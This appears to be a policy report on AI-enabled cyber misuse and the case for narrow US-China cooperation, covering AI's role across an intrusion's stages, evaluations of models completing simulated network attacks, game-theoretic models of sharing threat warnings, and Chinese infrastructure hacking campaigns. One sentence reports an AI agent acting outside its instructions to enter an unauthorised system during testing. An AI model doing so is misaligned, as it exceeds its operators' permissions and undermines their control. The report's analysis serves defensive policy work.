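# Preventing AI-enabled cyber misuse and global shocks as shared interests between rival states

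## What AI-enabled cyber misuse and global shocks are

AI-enabled cyber misuse is the use of an AI system to break into, damage or steal from computer systems, or to help someone do so. A global shock is a sudden disruption that spreads across borders and harms many countries at once, whatever its cause. Cyber misuse can lead to a global shock by disrupting critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications. Nearly all of this infrastructure now runs on networked computers, often using the same software in different countries, so an attack or a failure can do damage in other countries, including ones an attacker never meant to harm.

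The United States and China build the most capable AI models and compete over them, but each could also be harmed by what others do with them. Some analysts want the two rivals to cooperate on a few narrow dangers, some think a technological lead protects a country better than an agreement would, and some want rules for every state. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) by the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian. In September, the two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

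### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow roughly the same steps. The attacker looks for a target and a way in, gets in, moves from the first computer to more important ones, and then steals data or disrupts something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this sequence the cyberattack chain.

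Attackers often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that they can exploit. A flaw that has no patch, or update to fix it, is called a zero-day. Attackers value zero-days because even careful owners have nothing to install. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so owners have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), put the time between disclosure and attack at days and expected AI to shorten it.

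AI helps attackers a good deal in searching for victims and software flaws. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) that collect and summarise public information about possible victims. A small manufacturer that was never worth a week of a skilled hacker's time can now be one of thousands of targets in an automated campaign. Finding flaws has become easier too. Bengio and colleagues recount that, in the final of a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency relays reports, not its own measurements, that frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) can cut the work of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it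 from months to hours.

Attackers do not always need a software flaw to get into a system. They can use phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a file. AI makes these messages more fluent, more personal and available in more languages. Most of this is existing crime done faster, and according to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, OpenAI's reports on misuse often show attackers adding AI to methods they already used.

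For a long time, AI systems failed at the stage of an attack that required moving through the network. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, describe systems that lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. They knew of no real attack that AI had run from start to finish. In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

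Newer tests make both judgements look dated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built two simulated company networks and set models to attack them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the attack on the other, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. The same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The results are therefore good evidence about movement inside a network, but rather weak evidence about getting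 in or what happens once a security team notices.

In the last stage of a cyberattack, AI can sort stolen data quickly. Damaging physical equipment is harder. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and critical infrastructure, some techniques from office networks may transfer to the control systems that run machinery. But the attacker still has to understand the industrial process and the engineering of the particular site.

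The stages are worth separating because an attack succeeds only if every one of them does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models this as a product:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the earlier ones worked. In an invented example, four stages have probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.16. Help with the first stage cannot raise that product, since the stage already works every time, but doubling the third probability would double it. The paper's estimates follow a roughly similar pattern, with reconnaissance at 1.00 for every kind of attack and movement through the network at 0.65 to 0.80 where it applies. Reducing the effort that reconnaissance takes therefore mostly allows more attempts, while help at the hard stages makes each attempt more likely to work.

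The same paper estimates the probability of compromising a whole corporate network in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities of each stage gives 0.084, while taking the result directly from a test gives 0.60, and the paper does not resolve the sevenfold gap. The higher figure matches AISI's test, in which 6 of 10 attempts were completed. That test probably overstates an attacker's chances, because it skipped the entry stage and had no defenders.

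*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes between "uplift", in which AI helps a human attacker do more, and "autonomy", in which AI runs the attack itself, from reconnaissance to the final objective. Uplift enables more people to carry out attacks, while autonomy removes the limit that human working hours put on the number of attacks.

Defenders gain from the same abilities, because a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the owner first. The cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made both points in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), and mostly advised companies to get familiar basics right, faster. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) supports that advice, saying that AI makes a sophisticated attempt cheaper but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".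 This seems right for known flaws but less certain for zero-days, where prompt patching doesn't help. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that every defender would have AI tools by 2027. It expected some systems to keep pace and a large number to fall behind.

### Four sources of harm

Intelligence services and armed forces break into foreign systems to spy and to prepare for conflict. The NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, because they have the money, training data and expertise.

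Non-state actors are criminal groups, terrorist groups, companies and individuals that do not act for a government. Most of them will use or adapt models that somebody else built, so how easily they can misuse a model depends a good deal on how its builder released it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can make misuse harder with safeguards such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, or restricting who gets access. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. This openness also benefits researchers and organisations with little money.

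Sometimes nobody intends the harm. An AI agent given a legitimate task may act outside its instructions and enter a system its operators never meant it to access, as an OpenAI agent reportedly did during testing in 2026. Accidents such as a faulty update or a false automated warning can happen without AI, but AI adds new causes.

A government can consistently want to restrain criminals, runaway AI agents and accidents while keeping its own hackers. It chooses its hackers' targets, can call them off, and gets intelligence or military advantage from their work. It normally gets nothing from a criminal's ransom demand or a runaway agent. In Hass and Chan's interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that both countries are potential targets of non-state attackers and could act against them without broad trust. He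 also thinks neither country is likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI. Chan was not talking about espionage, but the same reasoning applies to it.

State and criminal hacking are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Some hackers alternate between working for a government and working for themselves. When an intelligence service keeps a zero-day secret for its own use, any criminal who finds it can use it too. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, can take far longer than a government has to decide on a response.

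Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes attacks by both state hackers and criminals, while malfunctions include stray agents and AI failures. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and the two they discuss are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. A cyberattack that brings down several countries' banks would therefore count as malicious use, not as a systemic risk. Xiao proposes the same three categories as an agenda for the talks between Washington and Beijing, but narrows "malicious use" to misuse by non-state actors. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on cyberattacks also covers groups linked to governments. The narrower wording excludes each side's own hackers, which may make the agenda acceptable to both.

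### What counts as a global shock

*Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief by the UN Secretary-General, defines a complex global shock as an event with "severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of the global population" that causes secondary damage across several sectors. The brief lists at least two in this century as of March 2023, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, defines such shocks slightly differently, as sudden catastrophes that call for measures beyond the capacities of states.

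Neither of the two examples began in a computer system, but the UN brief lists large-scale destructive or disruptive activity in cyberspace among possible future shocks, alongside pandemics, events involving a biological agent, and breaks in the global flow of goods, people or money. This report uses a plainer definition: a sudden disruption that crosses borders and harms many countries at once. That definition has a lower threshold, so a cyber incident could meet it without approaching the scale of COVID-19.

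When governments and their advisers discuss the shared dangers of AI, they talk about four kinds of shock: infrastructure failures, financial disruption, cyberattacks and mistakes. An infrastructure failure might be a power cut or a telecommunications outage that spreads to whatever depends on the service. In a financial disruption, payments stop or markets seize up. A cyberattack or a mistake could cause either.

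Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. It is uncertain how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders novices.

Loss of human control, the most speculative of the four, means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that gets into one company's servers does not qualify if engineers then shut it out. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this scenario but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

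The route through computer systems gets the close treatment here. The others come in only where they bear on it.

### The rivals, cyber norms and confidence-building

The United States and China matter most because their companies make the frontier models, and because what one side releases affects the other. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. If a strong model in either country lacks safeguards, criminals can use it instead of a safer one. Hass and Chan call this "safety arbitrage", and Chan proposes common, non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models. Russia matters because it has been a leading party to the international negotiations over cyber norms and has made its own bilateral arrangements with Washington.

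A cyber norm is a shared, usually non-binding expectation of how states should behave in cyberspace. Xiao suggests two such expectations for AI: agreed categories of critical infrastructure that both sides would treat as protected, and voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither would find acceptable. No court or police force enforces a norm, but it can still discourage bad behaviour if other states notice the breach and care about it.

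Confidence-building measures are more modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of misreading the other side without changing either side's capabilities. Xiao's example is a set of emergency contact points between the relevant agencies. Suppose an AI system in one country malfunctions and disrupts a network in the other. The victim's government sees what looks like hostile action and may have little time to work out whether anyone meant it. A call from a known official gives the victim something to check before it retaliates, but it does not prove that the event was an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack might make the same call.

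## The case for narrow cooperation between rivals

The case for working with a rival on a few dangers comes largely from people who have spent years in meetings with the other side. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Diplomats call this a "Track II" dialogue because the participants are scholars and former officials who cannot commit their governments. R. David Edelman of MIT, a participant and former US official, sees that as a strength. He says in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast conversation with Ryan Hass, that such meetings let people explore ideas while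 governments keep "total deniability".

Members of both delegations wrote the four essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Kyle Chan makes the main proposal, and Michael O'Hanlon, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng respond to it. All four think the two countries should cooperate against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, but they disagree about how much that cooperation would achieve.

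### Why the danger is shared

Chan starts from the claim that both countries are potential targets, since hundreds or thousands of AI agents could work in parallel to find a way into a bank or power company in either one. The argument holds even if one country is attacked more often, because their economies are so closely connected. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), technology policy specialists MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning from Yang and Zhang (2026) that a cyberattack which shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of COVID-19. Yang, a management scholar, and Zhang, a law scholar, think the prospect of "mutual assured economic disruption" should bring both governments into negotiations. Nobody can know the size of such a shock in advance, but American companies buy Chinese parts and would run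 short even if the attackers never touched an American computer.

Chan notes that American and Chinese companies also build the vast majority of the top models, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. The two governments can therefore regulate most of the supply through companies already subject to their laws.

Neither the United States nor China can prevent AI-enabled cyber misuse alone, because criminals can switch from one country's models to the other's, a practice called safety arbitrage. So each government has a stake in the other's domestic rules. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives this as the reason for talks limited to the most extreme risks.

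Zheng accepts the reasoning and calls cooperation between China and the United States necessary, but "far from sufficient". Criminals look for the least regulated system anywhere, so they can use a third country's model once it is strong enough. The objection seems right, and it means that an arrangement between two countries helps for about as long as everyone else's models stay well behind theirs. Qi adds that the worst risks arise where a capable tool meets weak policing and poor legal cooperation across borders. Better safeguards on models would not fix weak policing or poor legal cooperation.

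Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, hopes that attention to common risks might lead the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers" and less as technological competitors. Sun, a Tsinghua scholar, would begin with less sensitive, non-military subjects, and denies that the aim is a "G2" in which two powers run the world's AI policy. Changing how the two governments see each other would be hard, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because two states that see each other as competitors can still both want a ransomware gang to fail.

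### How much trust it takes

Edelman describes the dialogue as resting on mutual interest, without mutual trust. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, goes a little further in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), calling trust between the two "both unrealistic and unnecessary". If Chinese officials say that they take some risk very seriously and test for it, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But over a long technical conversation, officials can often tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about the problem and what they understand about it, even if they learn little about the other side's intentions.

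Several former US officials make the more hard-nosed case that talking to China is a way to learn about it. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sheehan thinks both sides benefit, because without any information about the other country's testing, leaders in each will assume that the other has dropped safety to win a race, and may feel pressed to do the same.

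Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That remark may reassure a sceptical senator, but it also gives a Chinese official who reads it a good reason to send diplomats who reveal nothing. Semafor quotes one sceptic, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The Republican James Lankford supported the talks.

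Chinese participants give trust a larger role. Xiao thinks that progress in official talks depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round. Brookings contributor Qi expects working-level trust to grow out of small, repeated projects. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the trust required depends on what each side has to do. "No trust needed" fairly describes the modest proposals but not the ambitious ones. A government loses little if it describes its general approach to testing and the other side turns out to be lying. It loses more by handing over the prompts that suspected hackers typed, since those show what its companies monitor. If it limits its own models and the other side cheats, it may lose a great deal.

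### What the talks should aim for

People who agree that the danger is shared still disagree about what the two governments should do together. The most modest position treats the talks as an exchange of know-how. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel," each country makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two compare notes. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says outright that the talks should not be a negotiation. Technical experts would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks: AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open-source models would stay off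 the agenda. Singer and Sheehan likewise reject any bargain in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Sheehan argues that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

Others want the two governments to agree on red lines. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. Zheng also wants red lines, modeled on the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

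How much that statement proves is disputed. Zheng sees it as evidence that rivals can converge when a risk is unacceptable to both. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Their reading is more convincing, because announcing what both states already meant to do is weak evidence that either would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

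The most ambitious aim is mutual limits on AI itself. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, and that this will eventually require cooperation. But McGuire thinks China will not accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up, and so would put off any such agreement until the United States has a larger lead. Some people in the AI safety community want to act sooner. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, suspects that Beijing would see this as a covert way to contain China. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated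 with Chinese officials, also rejects arms control as a framework for now, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Lewis said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve topics for official talks on value and feasibility. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. However, the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Risks from non-state actors ranked near the top when Kimmel combined the two ratings, but the former officials rated the topic's feasibility at 50% or lower. The sample is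 tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt the common assumption that non-state actors are the easy subject.

The modest position is the easiest to carry out but offers the least. Exchanging testing methods helps developers who don't know how to find dangerous abilities in their models, but it doesn't stop developers who know about those abilities from releasing the models anyway. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

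### Absolute and relative gains

The shared-vulnerability argument is about absolute gains, or what each state gets from an arrangement. Both countries would be safer, so both should take part. But that may not be enough, because states also care about relative gains, or what they get compared with a rival. As the political scientist Joseph Grieco explained in 1988, states have no higher authority to protect them, so they worry that a partner which gains more today will use its extra strength against them later. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it better off.

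Two replies appeared in 1991. Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter most when there are only two important states, because with several, a state that loses ground to a partner can make it up against the others. Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter when a rival could use them to attack without unacceptable losses, and matter less when it could not.

Snidal's result weakens the case for narrow cooperation on AI. Because strong models are concentrated in two countries, a bilateral deal can cover most of the supply, but each country also watches the other's gains closely. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists relative advantage among the concerns that could undermine the talks. Powell's result is more encouraging, at least for help that is hard to turn into a weapon, such as a warning about a ransomware gang. A better method of finding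 software flaws is easy to use for attacks.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, makes the problem more exact. Suppose that one government learns about a criminal group and can warn the other. The warning is worth *b* = 3 to each state, including the one that gives it, because the group threatens both and each is safer once the other acts. Giving it costs the sharer *c* = 1, perhaps because it reveals how the sharer found out. Each state then values an outcome like this:

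$$V = \text{own payoff} - k \times \text{rival's payoff}$$

The number *k* measures rivalry. At *k* = 0 a state cares only about its own payoff, and at *k* = 1 it cares only about the gap between its payoff and its rival's. A state at *k* = 0.8 is very hostile, since it would sacrifice up to 0.8 of a point to stop its rival from gaining one.

A state that shares alone gets 3 − 1 = 2, while its rival gets 3. It values this at 2 − 3*k*, which is better than nothing only if

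$$k < \frac{b-c}{b} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Below that level, a state gains by sharing even if it gets no warning back. Above it, things change. These are the values at *k* = 0.8:

| What the state does | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value at *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives a warning without sharing one | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Shares, and the rival shares too | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Does not share, and neither does the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
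| Shares alone | 2 | 3 | −0.4 |

A state does better by keeping quiet whether its rival shares (1.4 against 1.0) or keeps quiet (0 against −0.4). Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although both would have preferred the 1.0 they would get if they both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because the rivalry has changed, while the danger is shared as much as before.

Repeated dealing can solve it. Suppose each state shares as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other holds back. Let *d* be the weight that a state gives the next round compared with the present one. Sharing in every round is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). Holding back is worth 1.4 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

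$$\frac{1}{1-d} \geq 1.4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d \geq \frac{0.4}{1.4} \approx 0.29$$

That condition is not demanding, but it quickly becomes harder to meet as rivalry grows. At *k* = 0.9, the next round has to count for about 0.58 as much as the present one. At *k* = 1, mutual sharing is worth nothing to either state, so no amount of patience helps.

The example also bears on the dispute about aims. Under "safety in parallel", each side does what benefits it regardless of what the other does, which fits a rivalry below the threshold. Above the threshold, each side keeps sharing only because the other would stop if it did. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep such conditional arrangements out of the talks, at least on testing and safeguards. If they underestimate how intense the rivalry is, their rule against bargaining would remove each side's reason to share.

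States can get around this by sharing information they lose little by revealing. If the sharer loses 0.3 instead of 1 by giving a warning, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.9, and even quite hostile states gain by sharing without being asked. Chan's suggestion of "selective sharing", which China Daily reports from a Brookings event in October 2026, fits this approach. The two sides would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time.

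### Where the assumptions may fail

The argument from repetition assumes that each state notices when the other fails to cooperate. This is doubtful for warnings, since a government that conceals one looks just like a government that has nothing to report. If noticing takes two rounds, the next round has to count for about 0.53 of the present one for cooperation to last, instead of 0.29. If it takes five, the figure is about 0.78. Sometimes the truth will come out later, when a victim learns that the other side knew about the attackers. Limits on AI development would be even harder to check. McGuire thinks any agreement of that kind with China would be "impossible to verify". *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, takes a compatible position. It opposes binding commitments but supports continuous dialogue and voluntary norms, because these don't require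 a country to limit itself while its competitor may not.

The example also assumes that both states benefit equally from each warning. If *k* stays at 0.8 and each warning is still worth 3 to one state but 4 to its rival, mutual sharing gives the first state 5 and the rival 7. The first state values that outcome at 5 − 0.8 × 7 = −0.6, so it would prefer no arrangement, even though it gains 5 from this one. It would refuse whenever each warning is worth more than about 3.6 to its rival, roughly a fifth more than to itself.

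Technical cooperation raises worries about theft and about helping China catch up. McGuire says that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to close the gap. If so, Washington will assume that every technical exchange benefits China more. Sheehan would choose subjects by comparing how much they add to safety with how much they add to capability. Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Sheehan argues. Sheehan also expects both sides to benefit. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, but Chinese regulators have spent four years registering, testing and labelling AI systems, and the next advance in testing may well come from China. These reasonable points make an equal exchange possible, but they don't guarantee that suspicious officials will see it as equal.

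Cooperation also depends on whether the partners expect to still be talking next year. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks that were unrelated to the visit. Kimmel cites this as one of several cases where a political crisis ended a useful dialogue. In the example, the risk of a break reduces the weight a state gives the next round. If that weight is 0.9 but the state sees a 50% chance that talks will end for good before then, the effective weight is 0.45, which is still enough for cooperation. With a 70% chance, it falls to 0.27, which is just too low.

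Advocates have a partial answer. Hass, who has also worked on China in government, says in the Brookings podcast that seven years of dialogue brought "jagged" progress, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved things forward sharply. On that view, a bad year is no reason to stop. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US–China dialogues can last when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something of practical or strategic value. A fixed schedule seems to help because officials who expect to meet again have something to lose.

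O'Hanlon doubts that keeping the talks narrow can protect them for long. In the Brookings essays, he supports Chan's proposals but asks whether they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He ends his essay with a call, which he describes as a provocation, for China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence that both can accept. Few of the other advocates would make cooperation against hackers wait for that. But the 2022 Taiwan visit suggests that O'Hanlon is right about what threatens the talks.

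### The nuclear non-proliferation parallel

Supporters of cooperation, including Edelman, often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated. Fred Teng, the president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, makes the same comparison in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), another China Daily article. The closest precedent is the superpowers' work to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which they did despite a rivalry at least as bitter as today's. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they put forward identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. In August 1977, Soviet officials gave Washington a warning of the kind in the worked example, saying that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the site, Western governments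 put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place there.

Zheng explains why the system also kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists, even though the treaty mainly addressed governments. States tightly controlled the critical materials and technology, and took on duties to regulate companies and individuals within their borders. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left non-state actors little room to operate.

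Most of this depends on the physical nature of nuclear weapons, and Zheng doubts that it can transfer directly to AI. A bomb needs rare material that inspectors can weigh and guard, whereas AI models are cheap to use, have countless legitimate purposes and can be copied. O'Hanlon adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and notes that nobody has built a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. MacCarthy and Schonander defend part of the parallel. They think the United States and China could share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, much as the Americans and Soviets worked together on ways to verify arms control, such as satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. The analogy is looser than it looks, because a good test of whether a model can break into a network may help someone train a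 model that can, while a method for counting missiles doesn't help anyone build one.

Timing is another difference. McGuire writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Nine months later they signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience to draw on. The United States and China have not been through such a crisis over AI either, so advocates of cooperation are in effect asking both governments to act before one happens.

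The two superpowers also stood to gain from non-proliferation in much the same way. Each already had the bomb and wanted few others to get it, so they gave up little by signing the treaty, and the balance between them stayed roughly the same. Restrictions on AI models would fall less evenly. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese developers release almost all of their models as open source to spread them through other countries' technology. A rule against releasing the strongest models openly would keep those models from criminals, but it would also take away much of China's ability to compete, while barely affecting the leading American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models.

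## The case for relying on a technological lead

Opponents of cooperation argue that China is itself one of the main attackers of American networks, and that its promises about secret work are worth little because nobody can check them. They also warn that talks might slow the leading American companies or reveal their methods. In their view, a lead in AI doesn't require China's agreement, and defenders with better models could fix flaws before attackers with worse ones found them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks.

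### What each advocate wants the lead for

Bessent supports diplomacy as well as maintaining the lead. In the same interview, he praised Trump and Xi's recent agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and said it had nothing to do with competition. In September he had announced an American proposal for a warning system for AI incidents, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

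Trump's argument is mostly about regulation at home. He has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that stricter rules could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). He presumably meant that the Department of Justice could prosecute misuse under existing law. By November his position had shifted a little, though not in ways that would slow an American company much. Besides the agreement on military decisions, there was now a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which encouraged AI companies to let in outside evaluators,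 according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators with the access of an employee, common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify it. But he argued that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

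Amodei also agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". His two reasons, quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, were that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies were working to prevent, and that if those projects kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily. So for Amodei, a six-month lead allows at most six months of caution. This explains why, in his essay about slowing down, he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Some who favour a lead think even this much caution is a mistake. Leavy (2026), for example, titled an article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

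Chris McGuire would put off limits on AI until the American lead is larger, and he sees that lead as a way to get an agreement that constrains China. Given a secure one-year lead, Trump would probably keep it, Amodei would spend much of it on safety, and McGuire would bargain with it.

### The rival state as an attacker

The best evidence for distrust comes from two hacking campaigns, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon and American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, said that Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Many of the targets had little worth spying on, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services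 in a crisis or war.

Salt Typhoon was an espionage campaign whose hackers entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, according to a White House count in December 2024. They took records of who had called whom and reached some of the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

China denies responsibility for both, and a Chinese government agency has called Volt Typhoon an American invention. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure hacks, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan.

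Volt Typhoon also suggests that a state could promise to stay out of water systems and break that promise for five years before the victim noticed. The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking is the obvious test of such promises, and experts disagree about how well China kept it. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) expected China to keep hacking American infrastructure after the friendly summit in May. That seems a safe prediction, since a government that has spent years getting into a rival's power companies won't leave just because the two have opened a line for reporting accidents.

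But the campaigns are better evidence for distrusting China than for relying on a technological lead. The United States was ahead in AI throughout, and its lead stopped neither campaign. Volt Typhoon's hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, and they hid their traffic behind old office routers that the makers no longer updated. Replacing the routers would have helped more than a better AI model, although a good model might now help to spot an intruder who behaves like an administrator. Salt Typhoon was espionage, and the United States spies on foreign networks too. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

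### What a head start buys

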